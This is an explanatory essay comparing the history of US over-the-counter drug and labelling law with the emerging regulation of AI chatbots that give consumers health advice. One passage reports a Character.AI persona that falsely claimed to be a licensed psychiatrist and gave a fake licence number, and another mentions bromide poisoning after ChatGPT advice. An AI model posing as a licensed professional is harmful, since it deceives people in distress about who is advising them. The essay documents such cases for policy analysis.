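# What the history of over-the-counter drug regulation suggests for AI health advice to consumers

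## Why compare AI health advice with nonprescription drugs

An over-the-counter (OTC) drug is a medicine that shops sell without a prescription, such as ibuprofen or an antacid. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the safety, effectiveness and labelling of these drugs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, oversees most of their advertising. It took about a century of statutes, reviews and product withdrawals to replace the secret-formula remedies of the 1800s with today's OTC drugs, which must name their active ingredients on the box.

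People now also take health questions to general-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which answer questions on any subject. Regulators have not built a system for AI health advice comparable to the one for nonprescription drugs. The drug system is an obvious place to look for ideas because it also deals with people who have a complaint and are at home without a professional. It is much less clear whether its tools would work on a chatbot.

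### Four things the consumer does alone

*FDA Regulation of Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drugs*, a briefing for Congress by Bodie (2021), gives the criteria that separate prescription drugs from OTC drugs. A prescription drug needs a health practitioner's supervision because of its toxicity, its other possible harms or the way people have to take it. An OTC drug needs an acceptable margin of safety, a low potential for misuse or abuse, and a label that lets consumers diagnose and manage the condition and select the medicine themselves. Congress added the prescription-only class to the drug statute in 1951, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drugs* (2016).

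Treating oneself with an over-the-counter (OTC) drug involves four tasks, the last two of which make up managing the condition. Someone with heartburn first has to recognise it, though a heart attack can feel much the same. They then have to choose a suitable product, avoiding aspirin, which irritates the stomach, and anything that clashes with medicines they already take. Third, they have to follow the dose and spacing on the label. Finally, they have to know when to stop, since heartburn that goes on for weeks despite treatment calls for a doctor. A professional would do or check most of this for a prescription drug. The label takes the professional's place when the drug is sold OTC, and regulators allow the sale because they judge that the label is enough.

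### The same jobs, with a chatbot

People also use AI for these tasks. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 25% said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, 22% to get information about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked similar questions in late February and got similar results (27%, 19% and 16%). The polls cover correct use less directly. The closest figure is from a July 2026 survey by the polling company YouGov, in which 12% used AI to understand the side effects of medication and 11% of Gen Z used it to learn about over-the-counter treatments. YouGov's wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all adults or only of people who use AI for health.

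PBS quotes one such user, an assistant principal named Wilson who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and doesn't have time to see someone about a problem she feels is minor. OTC customers are in the same position. She is also diagnosing herself, because she has to decide that the problem is minor before she decides where to get help.

Some cases involve over-the-counter products directly. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes how Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a severe clotting disease, had ChatGPT review his medication list and the over-the-counter products he planned to add. ChatGPT flagged kidney risks and possible interactions. Another user, Ayrin Santoso, asked about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision, which the family blamed on fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a hypertensive crisis and a possible stroke, a blood pressure reading supported the concern, and her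 mother went to hospital. OpenAI chose both stories, so they show that ChatGPT's advice can help but not how often it does. Other stories describe bad outcomes, including that of a man who got bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT.

Much of the use of AI for health falls outside the comparison with nonprescription drugs. Pew Research Center found that 22% of adults use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% use them to understand lab results. In those cases a professional is already involved. OpenAI also counts between 1.6 and 1.9 million ChatGPT messages a week about health insurance, a subject on which the history of nonprescription drugs offers little guidance.

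### Where the answers come from

The simplest product is the general chatbot, which takes health questions along with every other kind. Services built for health have also been available since January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal, and then ask how their cholesterol was trending. The announcement describes the service as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". That wording has some legal significance, because whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose for which the company offers it. Researchers have since tested how well the service judges the urgency of a case.

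The separate space did not last long. When OpenAI opened the service to adult users across the United States on July 23, including those with free accounts, it let ChatGPT draw on connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), it made the change because more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space. ChatGPT might now consider a user's food allergy when answering a question about restaurants. It would therefore have been less clear in August than in January what a rule for "health chatbots" covered.

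People can also receive AI health advice without asking for it, because many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the links. KFF found that 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year, more than twice the share who had used a chatbot. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews, Google's version of these summaries. That figure covers searches on every subject, and the share that concerns health is unknown.

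### How many people ask

The newest poll from KFF (2026), conducted in May with 2,480 adults, found that 29% used AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Two other polls asked different questions and got similar figures. KFF's late-February poll found that 32% had used AI for this purpose in the past year, and Pew Research Center found that 34% ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons. A Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025 put the share at one in four, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

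OpenAI's own survey is the outlier, with three in five US adults reporting that they had used AI for their health in the past three months. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes the survey behind OpenAI's findings as one of ChatGPT users, which would explain the gap.

The figure of 40 million people a day is worldwide. OpenAI's report labels it "globally", and Axios reports it correctly, but Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* presents it as an American figure. OpenAI's subtitle, about how Americans navigate the system, makes that mistake easy. The American reading would not fit the polls. KFF's 29% works out at somewhere under 80 million adults who ask any AI about health in a month, and about half of them would have to ask ChatGPT on any given day. OpenAI has published no count of its American health users. Its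 worldwide weekly figure was more than 230 million in January, still 230 million in June, and more than 300 million five weeks later. That jump looks more like a late update to an old number than a sudden rush of users.

AI is still far from the main source of health information. In the YouGov survey, 8% of Americans had turned to an AI tool first in the past three months, compared with 24% for search engines and 22% for healthcare professionals.

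### What people gain

The case for selling drugs without a prescription has always been access. Buyers avoid the fee and the wait for an appointment, and they don't have to explain an embarrassing complaint to anyone. The FDA, quoted by Bodie, adds that OTC drugs stay cheap because companies can bring out many products under one public rule for a category.

AI users give nearly the same reasons. In KFF's February poll, 65% named quick information as a major reason, 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and 19% could not afford to see a provider, rising to 32% among users with household incomes below $40,000. Among users under 30, 38% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. The Gallup survey separates two motives that other polls combine: 27% of recent users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% were unable to. Without a chatbot, the second group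 may get no advice at all, and any rule that made chatbot answers harder to get would hurt them most.

OpenAI also emphasizes that seven in ten health conversations in the US fall outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. Questions spread evenly around the clock would give a similar result, because those nine hours make up only 37.5% of the day, and a smaller share of the week if weekends count as closed. Still, people can use the chatbot when clinics are closed. When YouGov asked Americans about the advantages of AI, the most common answer was availability at any time, at 37%, while a third saw no advantage at all.

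Privacy is the weakest of the parallels. Someone who pays cash for antacids leaves almost no trace, while a chatbot conversation is stored on a company's servers. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, notes that consumer health apps fall outside HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so users rely on OpenAI's promise not to use connected records to train its foundation models or target advertisements. A chatbot mostly keeps health questions private from other people, not from the company that runs it. In KFF's poll, 77% of adults were worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, but 41% of people who used AI for health had uploaded some anyway.

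Users are mostly content with the health information they get from AI. Pew Research Center found that only 5% called it unhelpful. This is weak evidence that the answers were right, since people usually ask because they don't know the answer.

### A fixed product and a variable one

The language models behind all these products write their answers piece by piece. Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on huge amounts of text, and then on people's judgements of its answers. It uses the tokens so far to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so a token with a probability of 70% is picked about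 seven times in ten. A different word early on can change the rest of the answer, so the same person can ask the same question twice and get two answers. Often they differ only in phrasing, but sometimes they give different advice.

Answers also vary with the user and the date. They depend on the wording of the question, earlier messages and any connected records, because the model works from all of this text. Users may also get different models. In July 2026 free users of ChatGPT got GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users could choose GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model for health. Companies also replace their models every few months. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The company's own monitors did the flagging, and it gives no starting rate,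 so readers cannot work out how many faulty answers remain among billions of messages a week. If the drop is real, it is very good news for users, but it also means that a careful study of the spring model was out of date by summer.

Every 200 mg ibuprofen tablet contains the same amount of the same ingredient, whoever buys it, and acts on the body chemically whatever the buyer believes. The FDA can therefore judge an ingredient once and apply the result to every product that contains it. An AI answer has no fixed composition to judge in this way, and it helps or harms readers only through what they decide to do after reading it.

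Those decisions vary a great deal. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 30 followed the advice and 12 cross-checked it, both lower rates than for search engines or health websites. The sample is very small and chatbots have changed since, but KFF's February poll also found that users differ in what they do next, with 58% of those who asked AI about their physical health later following up with a doctor. The outcome therefore depends only partly on the quality of the text. OpenAI had physicians write answers to typical health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. That result is impressive, but it covers only the quality of the answers.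 A user who leaves out a crucial symptom can still get the wrong advice, and a sceptical user can reject bad advice.

This difference can be overstated. An OTC drug comes with a label, and the label is advice. Like AI advice, it works only if the buyer reads, understands and follows it, and much of OTC drug regulation concerns the label. An AI answer is therefore probably more like the label than the pill. A printed label is the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot can ask about a buyer's kidneys and then, in effect, write a new label for that person. Usually no other human has read the new label before the buyer does.

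## Truth in labelling, from patent medicines to the 1938 drug law

Patent medicines were branded remedies sold in the 19th and early 20th centuries. Few were patented, because a patent would have made public a formula that the makers wanted to keep secret. Many contained alcohol, opium or cocaine, which could make customers feel better temporarily, whatever was wrong with them.

*Death in Soothing Syrup*, an 1890 notice from Quebec, describes an infants' syrup that was nearly 40% liquid extract of opium. The directions called for a teaspoonful every hour until the child became quiet. One father gave a single dose to a sick child, who slept until the next morning and then died. The local coroner knew of five other families whose child had died the same way. Some of these children may have died of their illness, but the syrup could have killed a healthy child even when given exactly as directed.

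Patent medicine makers claimed their products could cure almost anything. The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Johnson* (1911) lists products from early prosecutions, among them Gowan's Pneumonia Cure, which supposedly fed the lungs, and Tuckahoe Lithia Water, which its seller recommended for gout, eczema, malaria and Bright's disease of the kidneys. Newspapers earned a good part of their income from advertising such products. Some makers' advertising contracts let them cancel if the state passed a law that hurt sales, which gave publishers a reason to oppose such laws.

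Around 1910, some sellers published advertisements disguised as simple recipes, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*. They listed their own product among the ordinary ingredients and urged readers to have the nearest drugstore make up the recipe.

### What the 1906 Act required

The U.S. Congress' *Pure food act* (1906), usually called the Pure Food and Drug Act, made it a crime to ship adulterated or misbranded drugs from one state to another. A drug sold under a name in the official reference books was adulterated if it did not meet the book's standard, unless the maker printed a different standard on the container. Any other drug was adulterated if it was weaker or less pure than its maker claimed.

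Misbranding, the offence that matters more here, concerned the label. A maker committed it by printing anything "false or misleading in any particular" about the product or its ingredients, or by failing to state the quantity or proportion of certain substances: alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin, eucaine (a local anaesthetic), chloroform, cannabis, chloral hydrate and acetanilide (a painkiller). Government chemists tested samples, the maker got a hearing, and a federal prosecutor took the case to court. The fine for a first illegal shipment was at most $200.

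The Act still let anyone sell heroin to anyone, provided the label gave the amount. Makers could keep secret any ingredient the Act did not list, and they did not have to show that a product was safe or that it worked. The Act also did not cover advertising.

Bromides, salts that many people took as sedatives, were not on the list. The maker of a headache powder containing acetanilide and a bromide therefore had to declare the acetanilide but not the bromide.

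An accurate label could also fail to protect buyers. FDA's *80 Years of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) gives the example of Radithor, a drink containing radium that the businessman Eben Byers took for years until it killed him. The maker had accurately labelled it as radioactive water, so selling it was legal.

### False cures and the proof of intent

For a few years, officials assumed that the ban on false statements covered cure claims. They won nearly thirty cases on that basis, mostly through guilty pleas. Then they charged a man named Johnson over "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", a set of tablets and tonics. The labels carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act", so he was using the new law as a recommendation. The indictment alleged that the products were worthless and that Johnson knew it.

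The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Johnson. Justice Holmes accepted that the labels were false or at least misleading, but held that the Act covered only statements about a product's identity, which might include its strength and purity. He pointed out that the other kinds of misbranding in the Act all concerned identity, and that Congress had given the testing to chemists, who could identify a medicine's ingredients but were not well suited to judge its effect on cancer. He also noted that the Act punished shippers even if they didn't know a label was wrong, which he thought fair when they had misdescribed the contents but not for "mistaken praise".

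Justice Hughes dissented with two colleagues. He wrote that Congress had considered and rejected narrower wording that would have limited the ban to ingredients, and he has the stronger case on that drafting history. He accepted that doctors disagree about many remedies and that courts should acquit in those cases. But some cure claims are false on any medical view, and he thought the Act covered them.

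President Taft asked Congress to close the gap. In his message, quoted in the later case *Kar-Ru Chemical Co. v. United States*, he warned that "there are none so credulous as sufferers from disease". Congress responded in August 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which outlawed "false and fraudulent" statements about a drug's curative effect. The "and" meant that prosecutors had to prove a statement was both false and fraudulent.

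The U.S. Supreme Court explained what that meant in *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States of America* (1916). Eckman's Alterative cost two dollars a bottle, was 14% alcohol, and came with a circular promising that it would cure tuberculosis. Hughes, now writing for the Court, upheld the amendment and the seizure. The government had to prove an actual intent to deceive, though it could do so from the circumstances. Congress had chosen the wording to stay out of honest disagreements between doctors. The government therefore had to meet this burden of proof to regulate cure claims at all, which answered the worry that Holmes had raised.

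Banbar was a worthless remedy for diabetes, sold when insulin was the only useful drug for the disease. The National Library of Medicine's *Alleged misbranding of Banbar* (1934) records that a jury found the seller, Leo Banks Barlett of Pittsburgh, not guilty. According to the FDA, the government showed that Banbar did not work and disproved the maker's evidence, but could not show that he meant to defraud anyone. Juries don't give reasons and the FDA is explaining its own defeat, so there is some doubt about why it lost. Still, under the amendment, a seller had a complete defence if he believed in his product, or could convince a jury that he did, no matter how many diabetics gave up insulin for it.

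The FDA also writes that it could rarely act against fraudulent products, which is hard to reconcile with its record on Pabst's Okay Specific, an alcoholic remedy for gonorrhoea. The FDA took action against that product for misbranding 23 times between 1917 and 1934. The government could evidently win, but winning did not stop the product from being sold, and it did not always stop the claims made for other products. After the makers of Vapo-Cresolene, an inhaled coal-tar vapour for diphtheria and influenza, lost, they moved their claims from the label to the advertising. The company behind Lydia Pinkham's Vegetable Compound revived its claims on the radio.

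These examples come from a travelling exhibit that FDA staff assembled in 1933 to show the public what the law did not cover. Staff chose the worst cases, so the exhibit doesn't show how often enforcement worked.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, for some time as tablets and powder. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) describes how the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee brought out a liquid version in 1937, after its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and sent out 633 shipments. It did not test for toxicity, and the law did not require it to. The label gave buyers no warning. According to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*, it named no ingredient except sulfanilamide.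 Diethylene glycol was not on the 1906 list of ingredients that labels had to declare.

The patients, many of them children with sore throats, suffered kidney failure and died after one to three weeks of illness. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining bottles, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill had made.

The drug was a poison that had killed scores of people, but the FDA could seize it only because of its name. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none, so the product was misbranded. Ballentine writes that the FDA would have had no case if Massengill had called it a "solution". This absurd result followed from the identity rule in *Johnson*.

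The best-supported death toll is 105, given by both *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), a medical history, and the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP). Ballentine gives more than 100, and the figure 107 also appears. *An Unofficial Legislative History of Over-the-Counter Monograph Reform*, by Guo, Kingham and Spangler, gives "at least seventy-three" in a passage that draws on a 1939 law article. That figure is a minimum, and probably an early tally of confirmed deaths, so it does not contradict the later totals.

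AIHP notes that most of the victims had taken the elixir on a doctor's prescription. Medical supervision did not protect them because the doctors knew no more about the solvent than their patients did.

### What changed in 1938

A bill to replace the 1906 Act had stalled before the deaths and passed after them. The U.S. Congress' *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) is still the basis of American drug law. Its biggest change was that a company had to apply to the government before selling a new drug. The application had to include the drug's full composition, manufacturing methods, proposed label and reports of safety tests. A drug counted as new if qualified experts did not generally recognise it as safe for the use on its label, or if they did so only because of recent investigations and the drug had not yet seen much use.

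Under the 1938 law, a new drug application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day unless officials postponed or refused it, so a maker could sell a drug without explicit approval. An FDA history calls this pre-market approval, which overstates the requirement. Makers did not have to show that a drug worked until Congress added that requirement in 1962.

Older drugs were exempt from the safety review. A product did not count as new if it had been subject to the 1906 Act and its label had given the same conditions of use at that time. A bromide sedative already in the shops could therefore stay there without an application.

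Its label had to change, though. The 1938 Act required makers to print the name of each active ingredient in most compound medicines, and the quantity or proportion of certain substances as well. Those substances included bromides, which Congress had left out in 1906, along with ether, chloroform, arsenic, mercury and strychnine. But Congress did not put bromides on a separate list of drugs, including barbiturates, whose labels had to carry the words "May be habit forming".

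Labels also needed adequate directions for use, along with warnings about unsafe doses, unsafe lengths of treatment, and illnesses or ages that made the drug dangerous. The warning about length of treatment mattered for bromides, which build up in the body. A drug that was dangerous even when used as the label directed was misbranded, whatever else the label disclosed. This rule covered products like Radithor. Courts also had to consider whether a label was misleading because it omitted an important fact about the consequences of use.

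Congress stopped requiring proof of intent to defraud. Any violation could bring up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $1,000. Intent now affected only the maximum penalty, which it raised to three years or $10,000.

The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Kaadt et al* (1948), another case about diabetes, shows the difference. The doctors Charles and Peter Kaadt sold a mixture of vinegar and saltpetre to diabetics at their clinic in Indiana, and some of these patients reduced or gave up insulin. The injuries that followed included comas, damaged eyesight and amputations. In 1940 a jury acquitted Charles Kaadt of mail fraud, a charge that required the government to prove a scheme to defraud. Both brothers were later convicted under the 1938 Act of shipping misbranded drugs, and the appeal court upheld the verdict without any finding that they had meant to deceive.

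The comparison is imperfect because the Seventh Circuit could not tell why the first jury had acquitted, and the evidence may have differed. But the court's answer to the brothers' main defence, that this was an ordinary quarrel between doctors about treatment, applies more widely. The court held that the consensus of medical opinion is itself a fact, which experts can testify to and a jury can decide. Holmes had thought Congress unlikely to set standards where medical opinions differ, but by 1948 courts were deciding such cases on expert evidence.

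### Advertising goes to the FTC

The 1938 drug law still did not cover advertising. Makers such as the Pinkham company had fought hard to keep the FDA from regulating it, and a separate law that year, the Wheeler-Lea Act, gave the FTC authority over drug advertising.

Before the Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938, the FTC could treat a false advertisement only as an unfair method of competition. In 1931 the Supreme Court threw out the FTC's order against the maker of Marmola, an obesity remedy containing dried thyroid, because the FTC had not shown any harm to competitors. The Act let the FTC protect consumers directly. To stop an advertisement as deceptive, the FTC has to show that it is likely to mislead people about something that matters to their decision, but does not have to show that the advertiser knew the claim was false.

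That power also covers what AI companies tell their customers, because it is not limited to drugs. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation it began in the summer. It has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The subpoenas reportedly cover documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These all matter to people who use AI for health advice, but the inquiry is not specifically about such advice. If the FTC brings a deception case, it will be in a better position than the prosecutors of Banbar were.

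### Chatbots presented as doctors

Several state rules on AI health advice concern identity. California has long barred people without a licence from using professional titles. But according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the existing law explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that misrepresented themselves as medical providers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains that the bill subjects companies that develop or deploy AI to the same rules and enforcement.

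The resulting law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), makes the old restrictions on titles enforceable against a company whose AI uses those titles, and bans any wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Both parts cover the system's "advertising or functionality", so a company can't let its chatbot introduce itself as a doctor even if its advertisements make no such claim. Patent-medicine makers got away with a similar move when they shifted claims from the label to the radio. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The new ban does not mention intent, though some of the older provisions that the law extends may have requirements of their own.

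Pennsylvania sued a chatbot company without a special AI law. Payne (2026), in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*, reports that a state investigator searched for "psychiatry" on Character.AI, where users create AI characters, and found one called Emilie with about 45,000 interactions. The investigator mentioned feeling sad and tired. Emilie suggested depression, claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist with a British medical degree, and gave a false licence number. On May 5, 2026, the state and its medical board sued the company under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act for the unlicensed practice of medicine.

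The company replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. Randi Seigel, a health lawyer quoted by Payne, points out that a user created Emilie, so the court has to decide how far the company must police what its users make. Both points would be strong defences if the state had to prove intent to deceive, but they are weaker if the test is whether a person in distress was likely to believe that a psychiatrist was answering, since a specific licence number could undercut a general notice about fiction.

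Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from general-purpose chatbots. *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, an April 2026 commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center, reports that 26% of AI responses included one in 2022 and under 1% did in 2025.

Rules about how a chatbot identifies itself leave most of the problem unsolved. A chatbot that calls itself software and then recommends a dangerous dose of bromide does not break the new California ban. The Petrie-Flom Center makes a similar point about advice on street drugs, where the law covers implied licences but not whether the advice is sound. This is very close to the position of American drug law after *Johnson*, when the government could punish a seller for lying about what a product was but had much less power over wrong claims about what it did.

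### What an AI provider could disclose

An AI answer has no ingredients in the chemical sense, but a provider does know some facts about it that the user can't see.

The simplest thing to disclose is the version of the model. The company knows which version answered and could print its name and date beside the answer. Few users would learn much from this. "Opium" on a label warned anyone who had heard of opium, and the warning was still good ten years later, whereas a model's name means little to most people and may be obsolete within months. Disclosure would mainly help doctors and investigators, who could trace a bad answer to the model that produced it, as a batch number lets them trace a bad tablet to a factory.

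Sources are harder to label. If the software looked up web pages before answering, the provider can list them truthfully, though the list doesn't prove that the pages support the answer. But if the advice draws on the model's training, the provider usually can't trace a sentence of it to a particular document. A rule that demanded a source for every statement would encourage providers to add plausible links after the answer was written.

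Test results come closest to the "quantity or proportion" that the 1906 Act required. They are only useful with a baseline, which OpenAI left out when it announced a drop in flagged factual problems. A company can also publish only the test on which its model did well. The 1938 rule on omissions would be worth copying because, under it, a true statement counts as misleading if the seller leaves out a fact that changes its meaning.

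Texas has already acted against a claim of this kind. In 2024 its attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarises patient records for hospitals, over the very low rate of serious errors the company advertised. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures.

Sponsorship may be the most valuable disclosure for consumers, and it is among the easiest to make because the provider knows whether a drug company or supplement seller has paid for a place in an answer. An undisclosed paid recommendation in a list of home remedies would be a modern version of the newspaper recipes of 1910, and it would be harder to spot because the chatbot can fit it to the user's complaint.

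All of this depends on someone being able to check. Government chemists could buy a bottle and analyse it, but an outsider can't tell from an AI's answer which model wrote it or who paid, so a regulator would need access to the company's logs and contracts. To repeat a published test, the regulator would also need the same version of the model, which the company may have withdrawn.

### Who intends a false answer?

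A ban like the Sherley Amendment would work even worse for AI answers than it did for Banbar. Banbar's seller chose his own claims, but nobody at an AI company writes a given answer, so prosecutors usually could not prove that anyone intended it to deceive. The company knows that some answers will be wrong, but that does not mean it intends to deceive the people who receive them. A company that measured its mistakes and tried to reduce them would have an excellent defence against every charge under such a ban.

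Simply dropping the intent requirement, as Congress did in 1938, would cause a different problem for AI. A drug label is one short text that the maker can check before printing, while an AI provider produces millions of texts a day. If each had to be free of anything "false or misleading in any particular", even a provider with a very good model would constantly break the law. Its safest option would be to refuse health questions, which would hurt people who can't afford a doctor. Holmes's reluctance to punish "mistaken praise" is therefore more persuasive for AI than it was for drug labels in 1911.

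It makes sense to treat the two kinds of statement differently. A company's staff write or approve its claims about its tests, its sponsors and the qualifications behind its advice. These claims are few and the company can check them, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for false ones, whatever it intended. A false claim to be a doctor is a borderline case because the model may produce it unprompted, but the error is narrow and recognisable, and a company can test for it and largely prevent it.

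The medical content of answers needs some other standard. Free speech is one obstacle, although the Petrie-Flom Center notes that a court in a private suit against Character Technologies has declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The larger obstacle is practical. *Kaadt* shows that a court can decide whether medical claims are false, but judging one vinegar mixture took specialists, patients' histories and a full trial. A regulator would more plausibly limit how often a chatbot's answers to a certain kind of question are dangerously wrong, though someone would first have to decide which answers are right.

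## Which products the rules cover

American law sorts products by the purpose for which sellers offer them, a test called intended use. Sodium bromide, for example, is a drug if a company sells it to calm the nerves but an ordinary chemical if the company sells it to clean hot tubs. The drug and device rules don't apply to a product that falls outside the test, however people use it.

The current statute defines a drug as an article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. An article other than food is also a drug if it is intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. The definition of a device lists almost the same purposes but covers instruments, machines and similar articles that don't work mainly by chemical action in the body. Neither definition requires the product to work. In 1963 a court held that honey was a drug because the seller presented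 it as a cure-all.

### What counts as evidence of intent

A device's intended use depends on the seller's "objective intent", according to eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), part of the government's online code of regulations. That means what the evidence shows, not what the seller privately had in mind. The evidence can be labels, advertising, spoken statements, the product's design or the way the company distributes it. It can also be the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that isn't on the label or in the advertising. Intended use is separate from the intent to deceive that prosecutors failed to prove against Banbar.

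Some companies have argued that only their promotional claims should count. The FDA rejected this in the Federal Register (2021), the government's journal of new rules, and listed cases in which sellers had used labels to disguise what their products were for. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense and bath salts marked "not for human consumption". The judge told the jury to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the products were for, and the jury convicted all the defendants. A website sold the active ingredients of Viagra and Cialis "for research only", with the same result. In another case, sellers sold unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. The judge thought the lack of labels might even strengthen the government's case, since buyers and sellers plainly understood each other without them.

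The FDA was defending its own powers and chose cases that supported its position. As it acknowledges, the Supreme Court did not decide in 2000 whether intended use requires a claim, and only the four dissenting justices took the FDA's side. But lower courts have mostly agreed with the FDA.

Doctors often prescribe drugs for uses the FDA hasn't approved, and the manufacturers know it. The FDA doesn't treat that knowledge alone as proof that a manufacturer intends the unapproved use. But this policy applies only to products already legally on the market for at least one medical use.

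### The supplement law of 1994

Sellers of dietary supplements can keep their products from being regulated as drugs by choosing how they word their claims. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company can claim that a vitamin, mineral or herb affects the structure or function of the body, for example that calcium builds strong bones, without the law treating the product as a drug. The company must have evidence that the claim is true and notify the FDA within 30 days of first using it. It must also print a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. The FDA does not check before sale whether the product does what the company claims.

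The two kinds of claim can be very similar. Under a rule the FDA issued in 2000, "lowers cholesterol" is a disease claim, but a seller may say that a supplement helps maintain cholesterol that is already within the normal range. A shopper with high cholesterol could easily buy that supplement hoping to lower it.

In 2019 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, said the industry had grown from about 4,000 products when the law passed to more than 50,000. That growth doesn't prove harm, because many people want vitamins and most vitamins are safe at ordinary doses. The evidence on claims is more worrying. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department reported on 127 supplements sold for weight loss or immune support. One in five made a prohibited disease claim on its label, 7% lacked the disclaimer, and the companies' evidence generally fell short of what the FDA recommends. The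 inspectors chose those two types of product deliberately, so the figures don't describe the whole market.

The law also made dangerous supplements hard to remove from the market, because the FDA has to show that a supplement is unsafe, while a company selling a new drug has to show that the drug is safe. The FDA did not ban ephedra, a herbal stimulant linked to heart attacks and strokes, until 2004.

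OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" closely resembles the supplement disclaimer, but its legal effect is very different. In 1994, Congress decided that certain claims would not make a supplement a drug if the seller included the disclaimer and met the other conditions. Congress has made no such rule for chatbot companies, so their disclaimer is only one piece of evidence about what they intend. A new law giving chatbot disclaimers the same effect would repeat the 1994 arrangement.

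### From the device definition to the exclusions

Software alone can be a medical device, such as a program that calculates an insulin dose. A consumer chatbot that only produces text could therefore meet the definition too, if the company intends it for diagnosis or treatment.

In 2016 Congress removed five kinds of software from the definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act. The exclusions apply to each function of a product separately.

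| Excluded function | Does it cover a consumer chatbot? |
|---|---|
| Administrative support for a health care facility, such as billing and appointments | Only when the facility uses it for that work |
| Encouraging a healthy lifestyle, unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease | Yes, for an exercise plan or advice on sleep habits |
| Keeping electronic patient records | Possibly for storing and showing certain records, but not for interpreting them to diagnose or treat disease |
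| Storing or showing test results, with general background information | Yes, for explaining what a cholesterol test measures, but not for analysing the user's own result |
| Supporting the decisions of health professionals | No, if the user is a patient |

Much of what people want from a health chatbot falls outside the exclusions. Someone who uploads blood test results, for example, usually wants to know whether they are bad, and answering that requires interpreting them.

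When a product has both device and non-device functions, the FDA may regulate only the device function, though it can consider how the other functions affect it. The rule makes sense for an app with a step counter on one screen and a heart monitor on another. It fits a chatbot badly because requests for a dinner recipe and a diagnosis go through the same text box to the same model, and one answer can cover both. The FDA could still define the function by what the user receives, such as a list of possible illnesses, but the company can't simply switch that part off the way it can lock an app feature.

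### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA explains how it interprets the exclusions in guidance documents, which tell companies what to expect but do not bind them or the FDA. It revised two of these documents in January 2026. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the changes to the decision-support guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that many of the existing policies stayed in place.

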